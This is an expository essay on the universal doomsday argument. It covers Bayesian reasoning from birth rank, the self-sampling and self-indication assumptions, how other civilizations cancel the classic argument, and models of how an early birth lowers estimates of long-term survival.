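# The Universal Doomsday Argument: What Our Early Birth Implies About All Civilizations

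## The doomsday argument, and how other civilizations cancel it

The universal doomsday argument is probabilistic reasoning about how long civilizations last. If long-lived civilizations were common, nearly every observer in the universe would live late in one of them. We live early in ours, so long-lived civilizations are probably rare, and ours will probably not become one. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) first set out the argument in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. Gerig (2012) objected to their derivation and gave another in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) calculated how much the argument lowers the chance of survival under different starting beliefs in *Universal Doomsday*.

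The universal doomsday argument developed from the classic doomsday argument, which concerns only our civilization. The classic argument fails if the universe contains many civilizations, and the universal argument starts from the reason it fails.

### Ten balls or a million

Both arguments rest on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Gerig illustrates it with an urn that holds either 10 balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a million balls, numbered 1 to a million. You think the two cases are equally likely. You draw one ball at random and find that it is number 7. How confident should you now be that the urn holds only 10 balls?

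Bayes' rule starts from your prior, the degree of belief you held before the draw. You multiply the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the products so they add up to one. A small urn yields ball 7 one time in ten, so its product is 1/2 × 1/10. A large urn yields it one time in a million, so its product is 1/2 × 1/1,000,000. After rescaling, your degree of belief in the small urn is 99.999%, which is called the posterior.

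A single draw can shift the odds so much because you are 100,000 times as likely to draw ball 7 from the small urn as from the large one. The prior still matters. If you had initially given the small urn only one chance in 100,000, the draw would have left you at about even odds.

### From balls to births

The numbers on the balls now stand for birth ranks, people's positions in the order of births within their civilization. Yours is about 70 billion. Gerig multiplies the contents of both urns by ten billion, so humanity will total either 10^11 people or 10^16. In the first case, it will die out within a few centuries. If you thought the two totals equally likely before considering your rank, the arithmetic is the same as before, and you should be 99.999% sure that humanity will end early.

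According to Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the astrophysicist Brandon Carter first thought of the argument but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. The physicists Holger Bech Nielsen and J. Richard Gott came up with their own versions.

Gott's version instead assumes that we observe a phenomenon at a random moment of its life, so, with 95% confidence, its future will last between 1/39 of its past and 39 times its past. Measured in births, with 60 billion people so far, that leaves between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion still to come. Bostrom objects that this calculation leaves out prior probabilities. For example, a man who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not forecast its future from its age. Leslie's version includes a prior, and the later literature mostly builds on it. In Bostrom's example of Leslie's version, the prior is 5% for a total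 of 200 billion humans and 95% for a total of 200 trillion. Updating on a birth rank of 60 billion raises the 5% to about 98%.

Gerig and colleagues put the argument in a general form. A short-lived civilization ends with N_S members in total. A long-lived one survives the early threats, perhaps spreads through its galaxy, and reaches a far larger total N_L. The ratio R = N_L/N_S could easily be a billion. Let P(S) and P(L) be your priors for the two outcomes, and let D be the datum that you are among the first N_S people born in your civilization. If the civilization is short-lived, D is certain, since it has no other members. If it is long-lived, only one member in R is that early. Bayes' rule then gives

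P(L|D) = [P(L)/R] / [P(L)/R + P(S)] = P(L) / [P(L) + P(S)R].

The left-hand side, the probability of long life given the datum, can never exceed 1/(P(S)R). If R is a billion, even an optimist who gives early extinction only a 1% chance ends up with a posterior probability of long-term survival of about one in ten million. The classic argument is so alarming because hardly any realistic prior can offset a factor of a billion.

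"Doom" here means only that few births remain. As Bostrom points out, a population that shrank drastically could last a very long time without adding much to the total number of births.

### Observers as random draws

Applying the urn reasoning to births requires a principle that Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class. SSA only determines how you should divide your belief among the positions you might occupy, for all you know, and doesn't require that anyone was actually drawn at random.

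This reasoning is hard to resist in simple cases. Bostrom imagines a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are painted blue on the outside and ten are painted red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win. Leslie extended the idea across time. In his example, three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others receive one in a later century. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one.

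The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw. Its boundary makes little difference when all the hypotheses agree on how many observers exist, as they do in the prison, but it can decide the answer when they disagree. In another of Bostrom's cases, a man is created in Room 1 however a fair coin lands, and something else is created in Room 2 only if it lands heads. You learn that you are the man in Room 1. If the other thing would have been a second man, SSA lowers your belief in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, because on heads you might have been him. If it would have been a rock, your belief stays at 1/2. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals are intermediate cases, which Bostrom leaves open at that point. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that the reasoning doesn't depend on consciousness and applies even to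 rocks. The reference class is then whatever set of objects a given rock can fairly represent.

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which competes with or supplements SSA, is the rule that your existence favours theories in proportion to the number of observers they contain. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, illustrates its effect by imagining that God tosses a fair coin, creating ten people in numbered rooms on heads and a thousand on tails. Someone who uses SSA without SIA starts at even odds and, on finding a room number of ten or below, becomes 99% confident of heads. Someone who adds SIA starts out 99% confident of tails, because tails would create a hundred times as many people, and the low room number brings the odds back to even. SIA cancels both the classic and the universal argument when applied in this way to rival theories of the universe.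 It is controversial, and both Knobe and colleagues and Gerig and colleagues set it aside.

The two camps agree about a variant of the story in which God skips the coin toss and creates both groups. Of the 1,010 people, a thousand belong to the large group, so before looking at your door you should be about 99% sure that you do too. Twenty people have room numbers from one to ten, half of them in each group, so if you find that you are one of them, you are equally likely to be in either group. This reasoning doesn't use SIA, because everyone involved actually exists. A universe with many civilizations resembles this variant, which is why other civilizations matter for our own prospects.

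### Infinitely many civilizations

Knobe and colleagues argue from physics that other civilizations exist in unlimited numbers. They begin with inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast for a period. The repulsive gravity of a high-energy state called false vacuum drove the expansion, which stopped wherever that state decayed into ordinary vacuum. The decay in our own region is what we call the big bang. Decay happens at random, at different times in different places. In nearly all models the remaining false vacuum grows faster than it decays, so inflation never ends completely, a process called eternal inflation. The regions it leaves behind are called "island universes", and each is infinite when measured from within.

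The second premise, which comes from quantum theory, is that a finite region has only finitely many distinct histories over a finite time. In quantum mechanics, histories that are too similar interfere with one another and do not count as separate alternatives. In classical physics, a finite region could have infinitely many histories, because one could always specify the positions of its contents more precisely.

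If there are infinitely many regions that develop independently, and only finitely many possible histories, then with probability 1 every history with a nonzero probability occurs in infinitely many regions. Some of these regions contain civilizations exactly like ours up to today, and among them, these civilizations meet every fate that physics allows.

A finite universe would be enough to cancel the classic argument, provided it were large enough to hold many civilizations. An infinite universe also rules out a defense that someone might offer for the classic argument, which is to exclude aliens from the reference class. Knobe and colleagues reply that the class must include at least every observer whose experience is indistinguishable from your own, and eternal inflation supplies such observers in civilizations of every possible lifespan.

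The argument depends on f, the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, but infinity also makes this fraction hard to define, because dividing one infinite number by another gives no definite answer. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if you count in the usual order, but only a third are if you list two odd numbers for each even one, and neither list leaves any number out. Knobe and colleagues calculate the fraction inside a sphere and let the radius grow. They define frequency as the limit that this fraction approaches, which they say does not depend on where the sphere is centred. Gerig and colleagues instead assume that the universe is finite or that someone has solved the problems of infinite ones, so that f has a definite value.

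### How the two effects cancel

Suppose, then, that the universe contains many civilizations and that you know f. By SSA you should reason as a random draw from all their members together. For every civilization in the universe there are, on average, f × N_L people in long-lived civilizations and (1 − f) × N_S people in short-lived ones. Before you learn your birth rank, the probability that your civilization is long-lived is therefore

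P(L) = fR / (fR + 1 − f).

This is much larger than f, because long-lived civilizations hold far more people. With R at a billion, it stays above one half unless f is below about one in a billion. In a later paper, *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum (2004) found it hard to imagine that all but one in a billion civilizations would end early.

Now bring in D. As before, it is certain in a short-lived civilization and has a chance of 1/R in a long-lived one. Put the new P(L) and P(S) into the classic formula, and the R that came from the size of long-lived civilizations cancels the R that came from your early rank. What remains is

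P(L|D) = f / (f + 1 − f) = f.

The classic formula is correct, but the prior used with it ignored how much more likely you were to be in a large civilization before taking your birth rank into account. The result also follows without the formula. Every civilization has the same number of early members, its first N_S, however long it lasts. Early people are therefore spread evenly over civilizations, and a fraction f of them live in long-lived ones.

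Suppose a universe has 1,000 civilizations. Over their whole history, 900 of them each have 10^11 people and the other 100 each have 10^17, so R is a million and f is 10%.

| Kind of civilization | Number | Members of each | All members | Members with ranks up to 10^11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 900 | 10^11 | 9 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^13 |
| Long-lived | 100 | 10^17 | 10^19 | 10^13 |

Before you know your rank, you should be almost certain that you live in one of the hundred long-lived civilizations, since only about nine people in a million live anywhere else. Then you learn that your rank is about 70 billion. That leaves 10^14 people you might be, and exactly 10% of them (10^13) belong to long-lived civilizations. If all of these early people bet that their civilization will die young, nine in ten of them win. By contrast, if someone believes that humanity is alone and gives it the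 same 10% chance of a long life, the classic formula gives a posterior probability of a long life of roughly one in nine million.

Bostrom credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with first pointing out this cancellation, in 1992, and concludes more generally that applying SSA to one group while leaving out others who belong in the reference class often gives wrong answers. The lesson also applies to individual lives. A ten-year-old who compared this moment with all the moments of a possible long life might expect to die soon, but knowing roughly how many people die young and how many grow old cancels that shift.

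Olum offers a check from physics, where the right answer is not in dispute. Someone finds a radioactive nucleus in a laboratory and traces its age. If we only treat the moment of discovery as a random point in the nucleus's life, we shift our belief towards short lifetimes. That is an error, because an old nucleus is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. We have left out that long-lived nuclei are around to be found for longer. Once we include this, we learn from the age only that the nucleus has lasted this long.

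Olum nevertheless finds it odd that, under SSA, whether we should expect disaster depends on the existence of beings too remote to ever exchange signals with us. Bostrom answers that these probabilities are degrees of belief, not physical chances. Distant observers don't change the physical risk of disaster; they only change what an early birth rank is evidence for. This removes the worry about action at a distance, but the forecast remains very sensitive to the cosmological question of whether other civilizations exist. In the example above, the chance of a long future is one in ten if they do and about one in nine million if they don't.

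The cancellation uses only SSA and takes f as given. Gerig compares this to telling people that a coin is fair and then asking them how likely it is to land heads, to which they answer one half. In fact, nobody knows f. Early birth ranks are more common among observers in universes where f is small, so having one is evidence that f is small. The universal argument builds on this evidence.

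## What our early birth says about civilizations in general

To learn about f from an early birth rank, you have to treat f as unknown, like the bias of a coin you have never tossed. Gerig and colleagues begin with a prior over f and calculate the probability of D for each value of f. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over f. The chance that our own civilization will be long-lived is the average of f, weighted by that posterior.

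### How probable an early birth is

The probability of D for a given f comes from counting people. Every civilization has N_S early members, and the average one has f × N_L + (1 − f) × N_S members in all. Under SSA, your chance of being early is the first number divided by the second:

P(D|f) = N_S / [f × N_L + (1 − f) × N_S] = 1 / [1 + f(R − 1)].

The number of civilizations drops out, so it makes no difference whether the universe holds a thousand of them or a trillion. With R at a million, the formula gives these values:

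| Fraction of civilizations that last (f) | Average size of a civilization, in multiples of N_S | Chance of being early |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 9 in 10 | about 900,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,001 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1.001 | 999 in 1,000 |
| None | 1 | certain |

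As long as f is well above 1/R, cutting it tenfold makes an early birth about ten times as likely. Below 1/R, further cuts have much less effect. When f equals 1/R, the rare long-lived civilizations hold about as many people as all the short-lived ones together, so about half of all people are early, and a smaller f can at most double that share. An early birth is therefore almost as likely if one civilization in a million lasts as it is if one in a billion does or none does, so our birth rank is almost no help in telling which of these is true.

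Theories in which many civilizations last also end up with similar probabilities, even when they differ greatly in how many do. In a thought experiment with R set to 100,000, Gerig gives equal priors to universes in which none, half or all of the civilizations last. After the update, the "half" theory has a probability of about 0.002% and the "all" theory about 0.001%. Both are this low because nearly everyone in these universes lives late in a long-lived civilization, which makes an early birth very unlikely.

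The probability of D ranges from 1/R, when f = 1, to 1, when f = 0, so the update can multiply a theory's probability by at most R. A bleak theory with a prior far below 1/R will still be negligible afterwards.

The counting also works when civilizations vary in size. The chance of being early is then the number of early members divided by the average final size, so you divide each scenario's prior by the average size of its civilizations. Simpson (2016) derives the same rule in *Apocalypse Now?* by pouring numbered balls from many urns into one "super-urn" and drawing a single ball. In his example, twenty balls came from ten urns, and the ball drawn is number 3. That rules out any arrangement in which no urn held a third ball. One of the two remaining arrangements has five times as many balls numbered 3 as the other, so the draw favours it by five to one. Simpson's version also counts against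 theories on which many civilizations end before they reach our birth rank, a possibility that Gerig and colleagues leave aside.

### From theories to our own chances

If you knew f, your civilization's chance of a long life would simply be f, because the two effects of its size cancel. Since you don't know f, you average over its possible values:

P(L|D) = Σ f × P(f) × P(D|f) / Σ P(f) × P(D|f).

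The sums run over all the values of f you consider possible, and become integrals if the prior is continuous. The baseline for comparison is the plain average, Σ f × P(f), which is the chance that a civilization picked at random will last. You would make this forecast from the threats alone, before considering your place among observers.

Suppose R is a million and you consider only two theories. The hopeful theory says that nine in ten civilizations last, and the bleak one that only one in a million does. You find the bleak theory far-fetched and give it a prior of 0.1%, which leaves 99.9% for the hopeful one. Your probability that humanity will last is then 0.999 × 0.9, or about 90%.

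Now you take your birth rank into account. An early birth has a chance of 1 in 900,000 on the hopeful theory and 1 in 2 on the bleak one, so it favours the bleak theory by about 450,000 to 1. You started at 999 to 1 against the bleak theory, so you end at about 450 to 1 in its favour, and the probability of the hopeful theory falls to about 0.22%. Humanity's chance of a long future is 0.9 × 0.22%, or about 0.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the hopeful theory is true. The possibility that the bleak theory is true and humanity is an exception adds only about one in a million.

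For large R, Gerig and colleagues give an approximation that makes it easier to see when the argument has force:

P(L|D) ≈ 1 / Σ [P(f) / (f + 1/R)].

The chance of survival is small when some low value of f has a prior probability much larger than f + 1/R. In the example above, the bleak theory adds 0.001 / 0.000002 = 500 to the sum, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 500. A much less probable theory can have the same effect. If you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that only a billionth of all civilizations grow large, and R is well above a billion, your chance of survival is at most about one in a thousand.

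The update favours every theory with a low f, whatever causes civilizations to die out, so it doesn't identify the cause. Olum points out in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that someone who accepts the conclusion still has to explain why so few civilizations last, and must suppose that we have misunderstood something about how they develop.

### The 2006 formula and its flaw

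Knobe and colleagues originally reached their conclusion by a shorter route. They wrote f(S) and f(L) for the frequencies of short-lived and long-lived civilizations, took a best prior estimate of each, and updated the estimates directly on a birth rank N:

f_N(S) = P(N|S) f_prior(S) / [P(N|S) f_prior(S) + P(N|L) f_prior(L)].

Here P(N|S) is 1/N_S and P(N|L) is 1/N_L. Because N_L is much larger than N_S, f_N(S) is close to 1 unless its prior was tiny, so almost all civilizations appear to be short-lived.

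Gerig noticed that S and L mean different things in the priors and the likelihoods. In the priors, S means that a civilization picked at random from the universe is short-lived. In the likelihoods, it means that our own civilization is short-lived, because the chance of having our birth rank equals 1/N_S only in that case.

Suppose you know for certain that nine in ten civilizations last, and R is a million. Because of the slip, the formula gives about nine in a million instead, even though you already knew the true figure and your birth rank can't change it.

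The result disappears if S keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. If S refers to our own civilization, the two effects of size cancel and the update returns the starting frequency. Knobe and colleagues do this calculation when they reject the classic argument. If S refers to a randomly picked civilization and f is known, that civilization's fate has no bearing on our birth rank, so the two likelihoods are equal and the update changes nothing.

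Gerig's remedy is to compare two theories about the whole universe, one in which all civilizations are short-lived and one in which all are long-lived. Our birth rank has probability 1/N_S under the first and 1/N_L under the second. The algebra is the same as in 2006, but the priors and likelihoods now concern the same theories. Gerig accepts the 2006 conclusion when it rests on this argument.

These two theories are very crude. If all civilizations share one fate, the update is as severe as in the classic argument, however many civilizations there are. The 2013 paper also allows for every case in between by placing the prior on f. Each value of f is a theory about the whole universe, and P(D|f) is the chance of an early birth if that theory is true.

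In the two-theory example, the best prior estimate of f is about 90%. The 2006 formula would cut it to about nine in a million, but the correct answer is 0.2%, more than 200 times higher. The results differ because the formula uses only the average of your prior, while the correct answer also depends on how your belief is spread around that average.

### Can civilizations in general be doomed if ours is not?

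Knobe and colleagues hold that we can learn about civilizations in general from our birth rank, but nothing that distinguishes ours from the others. Garisto (2020) argues in *How to Select Observers* that this is impossible, because if we learn nothing about our own world from our place in it, we cannot learn anything about other worlds either.

His reasoning distinguishes between being in a world and first picking a world, then someone in it. For example, a prison might have a small cellblock of two cells and a large one of six, with one prisoner in each cell and the cells in each block numbered from 1. A prisoner who finds that his cell is number 2 should think the two blocks equally likely, since each has one cell with that number. But suppose a warden picks a block at random, then a random prisoner from it, and learns that the prisoner is from cell 2. The warden should be 75% confident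 that the block was the small one, because half of the prisoners there have that number, compared with one in six in the large block.

The large block has more prisoners who might ask where they are, which offsets the rarity of low numbers there. This offset doesn't apply when the warden first picks a block, with either equally likely, and then a prisoner from it. If the warden instead picks someone from the cafeteria, where all the prisoners are eating together, the answer goes back to 50%, because no one picked a block first.

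Garisto then considers several kinds of prison, which differ in their share of small blocks. In what he calls the inclusive case, all of these prisons exist and you might be in any of them. In the exclusive case, several kinds are possible but only one exists, as if someone had picked it before you woke up in your cell. He finds that your cell number shifts your beliefs only in the exclusive case.

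Universes can take the place of prisons, and civilizations the place of cellblocks. Garisto writes y for the fraction of short-lived worlds and ρ for the ratio of sizes. In the exclusive case, his posterior for y is proportional to the prior divided by y + (1 − y)ρ. In the notation used here, y is 1 − f and ρ is R, so the divisor becomes

(1 − f) + fR = 1 + f(R − 1).

This is the 2013 update written in different symbols. His formula for the chance of living in a long-lived world can likewise be rewritten as the formula for P(L|D) above.

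His principle is therefore sound, but the universal argument already obeys it. If you know f, neither your estimate of f nor your forecast for humanity moves. If you don't, the forecast equals the expected value of f both before and after the update, so the two always move together. How far they move depends on how uncertain you were. Take R as a million and two equally likely values of f:

| Possible values of f | Expected f, and our chance, before D | Expected f, and our chance, after D |
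|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 50% | 50% |
| 40% or 60% | 50% | 48% |
| 25% or 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0% or 100% | 50% | 1 in a million |

The existence of many civilizations removes any further shift that applies to ours alone. Knobe and colleagues still apply the general finding to humanity, writing that "what we learn about civilizations in general, we should also apply to ourselves".

### One true value of f, or all of them

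Garisto still doubts that there is any doomsday effect, because he finds most of the assumptions behind it somewhat unreasonable. One of these assumptions is that our world exists only once and has a single fixed future. He concludes that the universal argument needs the same assumptions as the classic one. But his own formula for the exclusive case needs less than this, because it applies to a universe full of worlds, provided that f has one actual value and you are unsure what it is.

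The main disagreement is whether this describes our ignorance. Garisto suggests that if you have no idea what y is, it might make more sense to suppose that every value occurs somewhere than that only one does. The fraction for the whole of reality would then be a known average, and an early birth would not change it.

But f already describes the universe as a whole, so it includes differences between regions. To cancel the update, you would have to know how common each kind of region is, not just believe that every kind exists. Eternal inflation doesn't solve this problem. According to Knobe and colleagues, each possible history happens with a frequency equal to its quantum-mechanical probability, but nobody knows how probable it is that a civilization like ours survives. Different guesses about that probability are rival theories about one universe, which is Garisto's exclusive case.

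Garisto agrees that we usually treat theories as mutually exclusive. He mentions the string theory landscape as a possible exception, since its regions could have different physical constants. He also shows that we can't use the date of our birth to find out whether all possibilities are realized, because the answer depends on the prior weights we give to the possibilities in each case.

Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, takes up the distinction but denies any effect even in the exclusive case. In one of his examples, experimenters wake you either on Monday only (the short run) or on both Monday and Tuesday, erasing your memory in between (the long run). You initially consider the two runs equally likely, then wake up and learn that it is Monday. SSA raises your belief in the short run to two thirds. Lacki objects that you would have woken on Monday in either run, so the fact that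 someone woke on that day favours neither. By the same reasoning, early people exist whatever the value of f, so their existence is no evidence about it.

Lacki has another reason for rejecting the SSA calculation. SSA makes being any particular person less probable the more people there are, so it also favours the theory that you are the only conscious being. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so if you gave that theory a prior well above one in 100 billion, SSA would make it nearly certain. This objection applies to SSA itself, which supplies P(D|f), and doesn't affect the step from f to our own prospects.

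## How much the argument changes estimates of extinction risk

The size of the update depends on your whole prior over f, so two people who initially give humanity the same chance of survival can reach very different estimates after accounting for their birth rank. The figures below leave out SIA, as Gerig and colleagues do.

### Three people who start at 50%

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carol each initially give our civilization a 50% chance of a long life, and that R is a million. Ann, who is certain that exactly half of all civilizations last, stays at 50%. Ben, who thinks that all civilizations share one fate, falls to 1/(R + 1), or about one in a million. Carol, who considers all values of f from 0 to 1 equally likely, falls to about 7%.

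Carol's result comes from averaging over f. The average of P(D|f) is ln R/(R − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. If you multiply P(D|f) by f before averaging, you get [1 − ln R/(R − 1)]/(R − 1). Dividing this by ln R/(R − 1) gives the chance of survival:

P(L|D) = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1) ≈ 1/ln R.

The exact size of long-lived civilizations has little effect on Carol's chance, because logarithms grow slowly. Her chance is 7.2% if R is a million, 4.8% if it is a billion and 3.6% if it is a trillion. Ben's chance is inversely proportional to R, so it falls to one in a trillion when R is a trillion.

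Carol's 7% is an average over very different values of f, the fraction of civilizations that last. After the update, she gives roughly equal probability to each factor of ten between one in a million and one. Her median is about one in a thousand, and she gives only a 5% probability to f being above one half. About nine tenths of the 7% comes from the one-in-six chance that f is above one tenth.

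### Several threats

A civilization may have to survive more than one danger. Gerig and colleagues suppose that there are k independent threats and that a fraction f_i of civilizations survives threat i, so f is the product of all these fractions. They give each f_i an even prior, as Carol does for f. For R at a million, the chances are:

| Number of threats (k) | Chance of survival before D | Chance of survival after D |
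|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.02% |

For large R, the last column is roughly k!/(ln R)^k. The update becomes more severe as k grows because a product of several unknown fractions is often very small. The prior probability that fewer than one civilization in a thousand survives is 0.1% with one threat and 18% with five.

Even the result for five threats is far milder than that of the classic argument, which would reduce a 3.1% chance of survival to about three in a hundred million. Gerig and colleagues conclude that our chance of long-term survival is about a few percent if the threats are not too numerous. Gizmodo's *Can the Doomsday Argument predict our odds of survival?* reported this as a range of 1 to 10%. With R at a million and even priors, that range fits one or two threats, but three threats put the chance well below it.

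Gerig and colleagues regard the even prior as a reasonable expression of our ignorance, but other priors can express ignorance too. Suppose you think the same fraction of civilizations survives each of the five threats, and you spread your belief evenly over the possible values of that fraction. Your prior chance of surviving all five is then 17%, compared with 3.1% in the table, but your posterior chance is only about 14 in a million, compared with 0.02%. The posterior is so low because your prior gives a 10% probability to the fraction being below a tenth, in which case fewer than one civilization in 100,000 survives all five threats.

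You might not even know the order of magnitude of f, and so give equal probability to each factor of ten between one in a million and one. Your estimate would start at about 7%, where Carol's ended, and the update would lower it to about 2 in 100,000. Astrobiologists have run into the same difficulty. Brewer and colleagues recount how an early estimate took life's early appearance on Earth as strong evidence that life begins easily. Most of that strength turned out to come from the prior, and the evidence was weak under a prior spread over many orders of magnitude.

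### An unknown number of threats

Gerig and colleagues also consider a model in which the number of threats is unknown, using either a Gaussian or an exponential prior. Each additional threat lowers the probability by a growing factor under the Gaussian prior and by the same factor under the exponential one. In an example of each with R at a billion, the prior chance of survival is about 40%. (The preprint gives about 80% for both, but its formulas yield about 40%.) After the update, the chance is about 2% with the Gaussian prior and about four in a million with the exponential one.

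The difference comes from how much probability each prior gives to a very large number of threats. Suppose that half of all civilizations survive each threat, and that the prior makes each number of threats three quarters as probable as the number before it. One more threat then halves f, the fraction of civilizations that survive them all, which makes an early birth about twice as likely. After the update, each number of threats is therefore about one and a half times as probable as the number before it. This growth stops at about thirty threats, where f is about one in a billion, because an early birth then already has a chance of about one half, which further threats can at most double. Thirty threats had a prior probability of less than one in 20,000, but after the update, numbers around thirty are the most likely. A Gaussian prior prevents this, because beyond some point its probability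 more than halves with each added threat.

Few people have firm views about whether the probability that there are thirty separate threats is one in 20,000 or one in a billion. Yet the forecast depends far more on such judgments than on the average chance of survival that people usually report.

### Applying the update to published forecasts

Published estimates of extinction risk are usually single numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from the forecasting platform Metaculus as of March 2026. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six for extinction by 2100.

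Surviving until 2100 is not the same as becoming a long-lived civilization. But some writers believe that the greatest danger is close at hand. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes Leslie's view that if humanity gets through the next century and a half, it will have an excellent chance of lasting for many millennia. If you accept this and treat survival to 2100 as survival of the early threats, the two forecasts give prior chances of 95% and 83%. With R at a million, they could lead to any of these results:

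| Belief about f | Starting from 95% (Metaculus) | Starting from 83% (Ord) |
|---|---|---|
| You are certain of its value | 95% | 83% |
| You think that probably all civilizations last, but otherwise have no idea | 44% | 19% |
| You think that all civilizations share one fate | 19 in a million | 5 in a million |

In the middle row, someone who starts from 95% gives a 90% probability to the theory that all civilizations last and spreads the other 10% evenly over f. Someone who starts from 83% gives that theory a two-thirds probability and spreads the other third evenly over f.

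The argument changes an estimate less when there is good evidence behind it. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman who learns that she is the last human alive. The same kind of reasoning should make her think it more likely that few people lived before her, but she would know a lot about past populations, so her beliefs would change little. We know much less about the fate of civilizations elsewhere, and the evidence against the bleakest theories would have to be extremely strong to prevent a large update. Even if you are almost sure that all civilizations last, a prior of one in a million for the theory that none do is enough to cut your estimated chance of survival to about half.

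### Which dangers become more likely

The update raises the probability of some dangers and leaves the probability of others unchanged. Knobe and colleagues distinguish universal dooms, which are equally severe for civilizations everywhere, from particular dooms, which threaten ours because of local chance.

The paper's main example is asteroids. The number of asteroids in a solar system may depend on how solar systems form, so if ours has many, similar systems probably do too. Suppose one theory of solar system formation implies that asteroids are sparse and nine in ten civilizations survive them, while a second implies that asteroids are plentiful and only one civilization in a thousand survives. You initially give the second theory a probability of 1%. With R at a million, an early birth is about 900 times as likely under the second theory as under the first, so the update raises the second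 theory's probability to about 90%.

Suppose astronomers have found an asteroid but don't yet know its orbit precisely, and they give it a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the Earth. Your birth rank doesn't change that figure, because civilizations that are hit have as many early members as those that aren't. Knobe and colleagues conclude that you should worry more about there being many undetected asteroids than about the orbit of each one.

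Likewise, the argument should raise our estimate of the chance that supernovae are deadlier to nearby life than astronomers believe, since that would be true everywhere, but not our estimate of the chance that a specific nearby star will explode.

Many dangers, including artificial intelligence, are partly universal and partly particular to one civilization. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about three of the five percentage points in the Metaculus estimate to artificial intelligence. The update raises the probability of a universal doom in which any civilization that builds very capable machines is likely to lose control of them. It does not change the part of the risk that depends on the mistakes of a few companies on Earth.

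Other evidence may already rule out one kind of universal doom. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) considers events that would destroy the Earth from outside, such as vacuum decay. It uses the ages of planets to derive an upper limit of one such catastrophe per billion years, at 99.9% confidence. The Earth's long survival is not evidence that these events are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have escaped. The events would have to be hundreds of thousands of times more frequent than the limit to wipe out nearly all civilizations within a few thousand years of their becoming technological. The doomsday argument should therefore mainly raise estimates of the dangers that this limit doesn't cover, including those that civilizations create for themselves.

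A low f need not mean extinction either. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum suggests that many hurdles together might explain why so few civilizations grow large. Perhaps only 10% survive the danger of nuclear war, 10% of those survive nanotechnology, 10% of those still consist of separate individuals, and 10% of those decide to colonize their galaxies. Nine such hurdles would reduce f to one in a billion. Olum finds this something of a stretch, but perhaps the best explanation available. The last two hurdles he names don't cause extinction. A civilization that merges into a single mind or stays at home may survive for a very long time while adding few observers. Some of the probability that the update takes from a long-lived future should go to outcomes like these, so the chance of extinction rises by less than the chance of being long-lived falls.

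### Does the argument tell us what to do?

Based on their results, Gerig and colleagues advise our civilization to spend considerable resources on averting known existential threats and on exploring and colonizing space. Civilizations that do so, they write, are more likely to be among the few that survive despite the odds.

Their calculations contain no variable for what a civilization does, so this advice needs further assumptions. The most favourable one is that our civilization, unlike the others, can remove one of its threats completely. In the model with independent threats and R at a million, the effect would be:

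| Number of threats | Before D: chance of survival, and chance with one threat removed | After D: chance of survival, and chance with one threat removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, rising to 100% | 7.2%, rising to 100% |
| 2 | 25%, rising to 50% | 1.0%, rising to 13% |
| 3 | 12.5%, rising to 25% | 0.22%, rising to 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.1%, rising to 6.3% | 0.02%, rising to 0.2% |

If there is only one threat, the argument strengthens the case for removing it, because doing so now raises our chance of survival by 93 percentage points instead of 50. With two threats, the gain from removing one shrinks from 25 points to 12, and with five it shrinks from about 3 points to 0.2. Removing a threat multiplies our chance of survival by more than it would have before the update, but the remaining threats now look so deadly that one of them would probably drive us extinct anyway.

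The same applies to particular threats. Suppose that an asteroid has a 1% chance of ending our civilization, and that the argument lowers our estimated chance of surviving everything else from 50% to 7%. Deflecting the asteroid would then add 0.07 percentage points to our chance of a long future, instead of 0.5. The lives it would save among people alive today still count for as much, so someone who cares mainly about those people has no reason to value the deflection less.

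Our civilization is also unlikely to be an exception. *Future filter fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) discusses this problem for the related idea that some obstacle ahead stops nearly all civilizations from spreading. If most civilizations adopt a certain measure at our stage and almost none survive, the measure mostly fails. Our decision to adopt it is then evidence that it won't work. To expect success, we would need good reason to think that few others try it.

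This objection is strongest against easy and obvious measures, which other civilizations are most likely to have tried. It is weaker if most civilizations see the danger and neglect it, because a low f would then be little evidence about what serious effort can achieve. We can't tell from the update whether civilizations tried and failed or neglected the danger, since it favours a low f whatever the cause.

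Another problem with the advice to settle space is that long-lived civilizations in the model are mostly those that have spread through their galaxies. Civilizations that settle space therefore grow large almost by definition, which doesn't show that trying to settle space protects a young civilization. If colonization were both feasible and protective, we would expect many civilizations to succeed at it, and an early birth is evidence against that. The update therefore also raises the probability that some unknown factor makes interstellar colonization impossible, a possibility Olum mentions.

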